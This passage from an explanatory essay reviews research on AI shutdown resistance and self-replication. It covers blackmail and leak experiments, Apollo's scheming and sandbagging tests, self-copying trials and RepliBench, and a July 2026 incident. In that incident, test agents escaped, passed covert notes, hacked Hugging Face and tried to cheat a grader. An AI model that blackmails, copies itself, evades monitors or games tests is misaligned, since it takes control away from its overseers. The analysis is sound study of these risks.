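Anthropic then tested the threat of replacement and the goal separately. One version kept the threat but gave Alex no goal and described its successor as having the same priorities. Another kept the goal and guaranteed that Alex would not be replaced, but gave it the chance to leak confidential documents to a rival company that shared its goal.

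| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and threat | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one model leaked a document, in one of 100 trials. Directly telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In a far less realistic version of the scenario, most models were willing to cancel an emergency call and let the executive die.

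These rates don't measure how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic knew of no such case at the time, and it had revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, mentions hundreds of prompts in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. Lynch was shocked that the final prompts also worked on other companies' models. Their results are better evidence of a general tendency, because nobody had adjusted the prompts for those models.

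### Apollo Research's replacement scenario

In December 2024, Apollo Research tested six models for what it calls scheming, which roughly means covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page states that several schemed "when strongly nudged to pursue a goal". In one scenario, an agent with the goal of promoting renewable energy learned that its company had changed priorities and would replace it. Some agents tried to copy themselves onto the new model's server. According to *Shutdown resistance*, OpenAI's o1 tried to copy itself in only 2% of trials and tried to disable its oversight in 5%.

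Hinton described an experiment of this kind at the Royal Institution in London in July 2025, and concluded that the chatbot "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine then examined Apollo's transcripts. The researchers had told the model that it should achieve its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. A company email explained why the model was being replaced and how it might copy itself. The magazine interpreted this to mean that the model didn't care about shutdown until a human told it to. Hinton replied that his remarks were based on a passage in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4.

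The magazine found the same problem in a story Harari tells about GPT-4, which hired a person online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots and told them it was visually impaired. Harari presents the plan as the model's own. The model did invent the impairment, but according to the transcripts, researchers had told it to hire someone, supplied the account and a false name, and prompted it when it lost track.

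*More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) repeated Apollo Research's tests on newer models, both with the forceful wording and with only a plain statement of the goal. More capable models schemed more on average with both wordings, though results varied widely between tasks. Without the forceful wording, an early version of Claude Opus 4 still schemed in almost all the tests, and the released version schemed about half as often.

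Apollo ran one test without giving the models a goal. Several models in the original study had deliberately done badly on a test of ability when a good score would have led developers to remove that ability. Apollo regards the no-goal version as its only clean measure of tendencies learned in training. Its other tests measure a model's ability to scheme together with its willingness, and models increasingly notice implausible details in the scenarios. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* argues that a single rate from such tests is unsafe to report alone, because some errors show up only when a person reads the transcripts.

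### Four explanations and their predictions

Researchers and critics have offered four main explanations for these results. They make different predictions about what would reduce resistance:

| Explanation | Clearer or less forceful prompt | Different training | No goal, or a finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading prompts | Resistance almost disappears | Little effect | Resistance disappears if the goal prompted it |
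| Reasoning from a goal | Resistance falls if shutdown outranks the goal | Effect only if the model's priorities change | Resistance disappears |
| Habit of finishing tasks | Resistance falls, but some may remain | Different rewards have a large effect | Resistance disappears |
| Imitation of human text | Resistance remains if the situation still resembles a threat | Different text has a large effect | Resistance can remain |

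More than one explanation can be right, even for the same model. For example, a forceful prompt might trigger a habit that the model learned from stories.

### Leading prompts

Quanta Magazine's criticism applies well to Apollo's scenario. Fortune (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found that scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the goal's importance. The team added that companies almost never stress a goal so forcefully in practice.

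The criticism applies less well to Anthropic's study, in which most models blackmailed the executive even when given no goal. Those prompts were leading in a different way, by ruling out honest alternatives. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that a model with only one effective option may be solving the problem in front of it, not trying to preserve itself. The review rates the evidence for self-preservation as consistent but weak, and notes that the studies it covers tested only responses to sudden crises, not slower strategies such as gathering resources.

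Newer experiments have found resistance even when the prompt does not stress a goal. In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that seven models would protect another model from shutdown. Researchers from Stuttgart and Oxford had agents supervise another system and shut it down if necessary. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026). These results suggest that resistance does not require a forceful prompt, but they are not direct evidence of a wish to survive, because the agents were protecting other systems rather than themselves.

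*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes another new test, which uses no threats. Researchers ask a model whether to replace old software with new, casting it first as the old software and then as the new. If the model invents switching costs when it would be replaced but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement, it is biased towards its own side. Comparing the two answers removes much of the effect of the prompt's wording, though the model is still playing a role.

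### Reasoning from an assigned goal

Hinton argues that AI models will try to survive because survival helps them achieve their other goals, and GPT-4.1 behaved as he predicts. It blackmailed the executive in 80% of trials when replacement threatened its goal, and never when it had no goal. Gemini also stopped resisting shutdown once it had finished the maths problems.

Claude Opus 4's behavior doesn't fit the argument well. It still resorted to blackmail in 86% of trials when it had no assigned goal and its successor would have the same priorities. Some models in this version reasoned that they had been good for the company, or doubted that the successor's priorities were the same. Others asserted that self-preservation was critical. The first two reasons could come from a goal the model had inferred, but the last looks more like something it had picked up in training.

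The content of the goal also matters. In the version without a threat, Anthropic tested Opus 4 with each of eight goals. It leaked documents in 84% of trials when told to protect individual autonomy, and in 2% when told to put ethical principles first. An argument that applies to almost any goal doesn't explain such a large difference, unless some goals also restrict what the agent may do.

Readers of Google DeepMind's study disagreed about what its results imply for this explanation. One commenter argued that models recognize that shutdown would interfere with their task, but currently give more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that the results show only narrow reasoning about the task, not a general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter answered that this reasoning will spread to more situations as models reason more and work on longer tasks. Both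 sides can accept the 100% compliance rate because they disagree about future models.

### Habits of finishing tasks

Palisade favors the explanation that some models learn during reinforcement learning to prioritize finishing a task over following instructions. They can learn this without a survival instinct if training rewards them for finishing tasks but not for stopping partway when asked.

This explanation fits the maths tests well. Whenever Gemini was asked to comply and didn't, it mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress in its written reasoning. A habit could also explain why Grok 4 resisted so often after being told not to, since an agent that weighed its instructions sensibly should have stopped. The study that found o3 increasingly tended to side with its grader makes the explanation more plausible, although it did not test shutdown.

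Models resisted shutdown more often when Palisade told them "you will never run again", according to TRT World. A habit of finishing tasks does not easily explain this, because permanent shutdown interrupts a maths task no more than temporary shutdown does. Google DeepMind's warning about replacement had no effect, but the version with that warning also had the clearest instructions, which may have hidden a smaller influence.

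Reinforcement learning might also encourage resistance even when a model has no task to finish. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, in which models with more training on human preferences expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. Those models were answering questionnaires, and the people who rated their answers during training may have preferred a chatbot that sounded more like a person.

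Palisade acknowledges that its explanation needs more work. A direct test would repeat the maths scenario, with the same prompts, on snapshots of one model taken at different points in its training. If Palisade is right, resistance should rise as the model receives more rewards for finished tasks, and fall if developers also reward it for stopping when asked.

### Imitation of human text

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler calls the imitation of human text the "mimicry channel". Models learn to reproduce the thinking of beings that value their own existence and seek power, and the right context can bring these patterns out. In this way, AI could acquire tendencies that evolved in humans, even if the AI itself did not evolve.

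Some of the text that AI models are trained on is about machines. Boudry credits the AI safety researcher Séb Krier with the point that models given a scenario about a rogue AI continue the story. Anthropic now believes the original source of Claude's blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company specifically mentions science fiction. The machines in such stories have a human fear of death, which the model may have picked up from the fiction.

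Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, think models learn this behavior from much more than fiction. They treat blackmail as an extreme form of bargaining, in which one side has most of the power and demands something in return for not using it. Treaties, debt negotiations and trade disputes contain milder versions of this. A model trained on records of them will normally cooperate, because people normally do, but may turn to coercion when the stakes are high and it has few other options. Anthropic's scenario had both features, and models behaved well when it included neither a threat nor a conflict.

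The theory explains that pattern but would also fit many others, because people have also written about accepting dismissal with dignity. It doesn't explain why Opus 4 usually blackmailed when given no goal while GPT-4.1 never did, although both had presumably learned from much the same kinds of text. Later training must account for some of the difference.

Anthropic also asked Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test or a real workplace before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of trials where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of trials where it said it was in a test. If models were only playing a villain in an obvious story, one might expect them to misbehave at least as often when they recognised the story. However, a safety test is also a familiar kind of story, one in which the model is expected to play a well-behaved assistant. What a model writes about its situation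 may also differ from what determines its behaviour.

The best evidence for imitation comes from changes to training. In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic tested whether later training had rewarded the bad behaviour or merely failed to remove it. It put a smaller model through a reduced version of that training. The rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, which suggested that most of the problem came from pretraining. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use, so it did little to prepare the model for work as an agent.

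### Whether learned patterns are easy to change

Drexler argues that patterns learned from text are easier to modify than the drives around which evolution built organisms. Anthropic's later experiments support the part about learned patterns. Anthropic first trained a model on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the test, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's values and reasons, the rate fell to 3%.

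Anthropic obtained the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much data by using very different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. In another experiment, documents about the principles Claude should follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. The imitation explanation predicts this result, since the texts had nothing to do with the test scenario. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in the original test.

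This was a fast change compared with the taming of dogs. Further training can also reverse it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on individual answers that present a model's continued operation as worth preserving. In later conversations, these models argued against being shut down or replaced, citing unfinished work and their knowledge of the user. Anyone who can train a model further could therefore restore the resistance to shutdown that its developer removed.

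Sornette and colleagues expect any suppression of coercive strategies to be "conditional, fragile, and context-dependent", much as human self-control fails under stress. Some evidence supports this. After training on similar scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models from six developers. In one simulated research project, the agent had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 trials, 11 times in secret. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly, though many interfered and told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such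 failures, so the rates can't be used to rank the models. But the results show that a model that passes the old blackmail test may still misbehave when it objects to its instructions.

These experiments can't establish the second half of Drexler's comparison, because nobody has built an AI around a basic survival drive and then tried to train the drive away. Claude's behaviour may have changed quickly because it came from text, or because developers can adjust a model's weights directly. If direct adjustment is the reason, developers might be able to change a basic drive just as quickly.

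### Acting to survive without a survival instinct

None of the four explanations requires a model to fear death or to have inherited a survival instinct. So even if Boudry, Pinker and LeCun are right that AI has no evolved will to survive, people could still have trouble switching it off.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions worked well on the maths problems, where models did not know which of two orders took priority. They worked less well against blackmail, which Opus 4 still attempted in more than a third of trials after Anthropic had forbidden it. If the cause is a habit of finishing tasks, developers would need to change what they reward, and new stories about kind machines might do little.

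One case is harder to attribute to a staged threat because it happened during real work. 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model working as a research assistant read in a company chat that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered arranging for an outside process to restart it, then dropped the idea. It saved notes for a handover, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. After receiving the key, it moved its work to the new system by itself.

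A conscientious employee might do much the same before an office move, and the OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams did not class the behaviour as misalignment. But he warned that other failures could be more serious in a model that thinks about and prepares for shutdown. The skill that kept a research project going through an update could also keep a harmful project going after someone tried to stop it.

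## Whether AI systems can reproduce outside human control

A model that avoids one shutdown has only gained time, because its developer can try again. Stopping it would be much harder if it could copy itself to computers its developer does not control. If those copies also varied and competed, they could evolve with no one choosing which survived, and both sides of the breeding debate agree that this would be dangerous. It would require five things:

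- Copying without permission: the system has to obtain its own weights and start a working copy elsewhere.
- Computing power: every copy needs chips to run on, and someone has to pay for them or fail to notice their use.
- Persistence: copies have to last long enough to make more copies.
- Inherited variation: copies have to differ in ways that they pass on.
- Many generations: selection needs time to build up traits that nobody wanted.

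### Copying without permission

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test, in which researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told 32 AI systems to copy themselves. Each was an agent that could type commands on a machine holding its weights and code. The researchers gave it the password to a second, virtual machine but no instructions for making the copy, and it had to discover that some necessary software was missing. A trial succeeded if the copy ran separately and answered a greeting within the time limit, which was 40 minutes for small models and two hours for large ones.

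Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two, built on models from Mistral and Alibaba, each succeeded seven times. One with 14 billion weights, few enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. Some of the other 21 may have had the ability too, since a system that succeeds 20% of the time will fail ten trials in a row about 11% of the time.

Copying is therefore a fairly ordinary computing task, and today's much more capable models should do it more easily. But the researchers asked for the copy, gave the systems access to the weights and supplied the second machine, so the systems did not escape anyone's control. The researchers also used only models with public weights. An agent built on a model that a company keeps on its own servers could copy its program and notes, but the copy would have to send every request to the company, which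 could cut it off.

Pan and colleagues also describe a few successes in harder settings. In one, an agent with a long-term goal learned during an unrelated task that people intended to shut it down, and it copied itself without being told to. Müller and colleagues cite this as self-replication without explicit prompting, though the goal and the threat may have prompted it, as they did in some of the shutdown experiments. Müller and colleagues also cite 2026 research in which models made unauthorised copies of themselves.

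### Computing power and persistence

*RepliBench*, a broader set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures four abilities separately: obtaining model weights, acquiring money or computing power, starting copies on new machines, and keeping them running while avoiding human control. In the original tests, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of 9 groups. Models could rent computers and handle cryptocurrency, but all failed a simulated identity check like those banks use.

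Those scores measure how often a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts at a task, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts would score about 52%. A model can keep retrying with little risk when nobody is watching, but a failed attempt to steal weights could alert the developer.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives newer scores. On 11 of the 20 groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were still weakest at starting copies on new machines and keeping access to them. A system with a 60% chance of completing each of four steps in a row would complete all four only 13% of the time. The institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, and warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world or would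 try to.

These results are more than a year old, and related abilities have grown quickly since. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of computer security tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and reports that two later models exceeded that trend. At that rate, the length grows about tenfold in 16 months. Replication ability may not have improved as fast, but the 2025 scores are poor evidence that models still can't replicate themselves.

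Memory also limits where a large model could copy itself. The second machine in the Fudan tests had one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights fills 2 terabytes, so just holding it would take 25 such chips, or seven if the copy stored each weight in a quarter of the space. A small model could run undetected on far more machines, but it would be worse at breaking into them.

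Whether copies spread depends on how many new working copies each one makes, on average, before people remove it. Epidemiologists call the equivalent number for a disease R. If R is 0.8, a population of 100 copies shrinks to about 11 after ten generations, and if R is 1.2, it grows to about 620. Nobody has measured R for an AI system, but an incident in 2026 gave some indication of how long agents can keep operating in places they are not allowed to be.

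### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and some to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing how well these models could attack software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards and meant to keep the agents off the internet.

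In May, agents in training started leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, at first to ask for missing files. Their heavy use of the store crashed it in early July, and OpenAI wiped the notes when rebuilding it. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave notes and had reached the internet again. According to OpenAI's technical report, they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

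Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. It had logged more than 17,000 events and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models or datasets on its site. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the Hugging Face incident the next day.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Most agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days without any effect on their scores. OpenAI blames the attacks on cheating, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and agents' readiness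 to adopt one another's goals, none of which requires a wish to survive.

| Requirement | What the incident showed |
|---|---|
| Copying without permission | Agents copied data, code and passwords, but neither company describes an agent copying its own weights |
| Computing power | Agents ran commands on outside servers, but neither company describes a model running there |
| Persistence | Agents restored their means of communication after OpenAI wiped it, and had internet access for 11 days before OpenAI noticed |
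| Inherited variation | Techniques and goals passed between agents through notes |
| Many generations | Not shown, because the agents did not reproduce |

Hugging Face describes a swarm of short-lived virtual machines, directed by control software that moved itself between public services. A commenter on Boudry's essay called this "functional self-preservation and replication". This setup made the intrusion harder to stop, but OpenAI had started the agents and could end them by stopping the test. Stopping the test would not have ended a system whose weights were on someone else's computers.

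The agents also lasted as long as they did partly because people let them. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test and found the improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop. OpenAI says that the monitors it used elsewhere to read models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The incident is good evidence that agents can outlast inattentive supervision, but weaker evidence of how they would fare against people determined to remove them.

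### Inherited variation and many generations

Exact copies would never evolve, so a system spreading by itself would have to alter its copies to evolve. Retraining the weights takes a lot of computing power, but the system could instead rewrite its instructions, skills and memory, and its copies could inherit those changes. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a 2026 method that lets an agent rewrite all three during a single unbroken run.

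OpenAI's agents also reused successful techniques they had read about, and goals spread among them in the same way. One agent had decided that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another agent posted an order to go ahead. Others read the notes and refused to take part. This is closer to the spread of a custom than to reproduction, because no agent had offspring.

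The habit of leaving notes also continued after the notes were gone. The agents that restored the message board in July used a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed, and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to that model. Similarly, in simulations by Papale and colleagues, a type of unit could return after an extinction because it had changed the surroundings that produced the next generation. For the OpenAI agents, those surroundings included the company's training, which it can change.

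An AI system that copied itself every two hours, the longest time allowed in the Fudan tests, would go through more than 4,000 generations in a year. If the number of copies doubled each time, there would be a million in less than two days, and they would soon run out of chips. After that, a new copy could start only on chips where an old one had stopped. If defenders deleted some copies, the ones they missed would copy themselves onto the freed chips.

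### What biology suggests

Müller and colleagues compare this process to antibiotic resistance. Boudry accepts the comparison and adds that people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. Smallpox had no animal host from which it could return. A self-copying program would be harder to eradicate in this respect, because one forgotten file could restart the population years later. But bacteria evolve resistance partly because they are so numerous. A few hundred copies of an AI system would have far fewer chances to produce a resistant variant by accident, and would have to make up for this with deliberate changes.

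Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins, partly because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and viruses often become less deadly over time. But the record is biased, because a parasite that destroyed its only host would have died out with it, and biologists would probably never have seen either. A parasite with several hosts can also survive the loss of one. For example, a fungus that infects many amphibian species has probably wiped out dozens of them.

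Boudry mentions one exception: early humans helped drive many large animals to extinction. He considers it a poor guide to AI because those animals had no intelligent defenders, while feral AI systems would have to compete with obedient ones. But people worry about AI because it might have the kind of advantage over humans that humans had over mammoths, so the exception resembles the feared case more than the rule does. The hunters may not even have noticed the decline. A herd that grows by 3% a year while hunters kill 5% halves in about 34 years and falls to a thousandth of its size in about 340. AI systems that slowly took over land or electricity could harm people just as gradually.

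Boudry considers computer viruses the closest analogue to feral AI. Some already alter their own code to avoid detection, yet defenders have always caught up before a virus infected every computer. Even so, the White House estimated that NotPetya, a program that spread in 2017, did about $10 billion in damage. The comparison is imperfect. A virus usually depends on its author to find new weaknesses in software, whereas OpenAI's agents found several by themselves. But a highly capable model can run on fewer computers than a virus, which can run on almost any.

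The July incident gives some support to Boudry's hope that obedient AI will help to hunt down disobedient AI. Hugging Face used AI to help detect the intrusion, and AI agents to reconstruct it in hours instead of days. But the leading commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to run GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. Obedient AI can therefore fail as a defender by being too cautious, as well as by secretly helping the attacker.

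### How near the danger is

Müller and colleagues asked in their original paper whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", after the city where the COVID-19 pandemic began. Boudry calls the comparison overblown. The virus came from a lineage that natural selection had shaped in wild animals over a very long time, while AI systems have always been under human control.

Müller and colleagues reply that Boudry misread them. They meant that scientists already knew how animal diseases reach humans, and that stricter rules could have made this less likely. Boudry answers that nobody could have listed every route in advance, and that before 2020 many epidemiologists expected the next pandemic to be influenza. Rules on live animal markets would have reduced the risk but not removed it. Müller and colleagues agree with Boudry that existing cases of self-copying did not result from evolution,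 but think these cases make a transition to uncontrolled evolution possible.

Boudry's point about history is weaker for AI than for viruses. A virus can become good at infecting people only through selection, but OpenAI's agents became good at breaking into computers through training. A first escape would therefore not require a history of selection. Selection would matter afterwards, if copies survived but were not yet good enough at spreading.

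When R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one copy produces an average of 1/(1 − R) copies, including the first, before it dies out. That is 5 copies if R is 0.8 and 50 if R is 0.98, so the second outbreak gives a better-adapted variant about ten times as many chances to appear. The danger can therefore grow a good deal while every outbreak still dies out, and people who judged the risk by how the last one ended would not notice the increase.

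### Whether to act before there is proof

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when damage could be serious or irreversible. They add that when some experts think society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome in the range of expert opinion. They also find it alarming that Hendrycks reached conclusions similar to their own. Because their paper draws on Hendrycks's, this agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be.

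Boudry thinks the principle is biased towards the status quo because it covers the risks of a new technology but not the harm of going without it. His examples include nuclear power, whose opponents prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels, and the COVID-19 vaccine that several countries suspended over blood clots, even though the disease caused far more. He also doubts that AI expertise is enough to judge whether machines will have goals of their own, which he thinks requires knowledge of psychology and biology.

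Boudry still accepts some precaution. He cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who criticizes the precautionary principle but accepts an "anti-catastrophe principle" for terrible and irreversible risks. Boudry grants that if the most worried experts are right, no benefit of AI would justify the risk.

The Rio wording is also milder than Müller and colleagues' version, because it asks only for measures that are worth their cost. A restriction meets that standard if

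Δp × L > C

where Δp is how much it lowers the chance of disaster, L is the loss in a disaster and C is the cost of the restriction. If the loss would be 10,000 times the cost, lowering the chance by one in 10,000 is enough. A restriction that cost 1,000 times as much would have to lower it by ten percentage points. Few products need to copy themselves freely across the internet, so a ban on releasing agents that do so is cheap, and Boudry supports one. Their disagreement matters more for costly measures, such as limits on publishing the weights of capable models.

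### Limits on replication

Pan and colleagues trace concern about AI self-replication to the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which thousands of researchers and industry leaders endorsed. They note that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all class it among the gravest risks. Since July, OpenAI has tightened access to its model weights and begun to isolate its test environments more strictly. When a severe alert arrives, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A rule like this might have stopped the agents in June, but it applies only to OpenAI.

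The July incident illustrates why Rana and Singh think testing a model's abilities is not enough. Four of the five features they want regulators to check were clearly present: OpenAI's agents kept notes, devised new techniques, faced a test that rewarded success and could act on the outside world. There was no clear evidence that the agents could copy themselves, so a regulator who checked only whether the weights had been copied would have found nothing wrong.

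Rana and Singh propose keeping lineage records, banning agents that acquire their own cloud computing, and giving every agent variant a digital signature that its developer can revoke. They also want independent logs of risky actions, and tests of whether an agent still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. A stolen copy would keep running after its signature was revoked, so signatures would work only if the companies that rent out computers refused to run agents without a valid one.

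Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but do not propose numbers. R would be a natural measure for replication, and the limit would have to be well below 1 to leave time to respond. If R doubled every eight months, it would take eight months to rise from 0.5 to 1, but about five weeks to rise from 0.9 to 1. Regulators would have to estimate R in sealed networks, because measuring it on the open internet would mean releasing the system.
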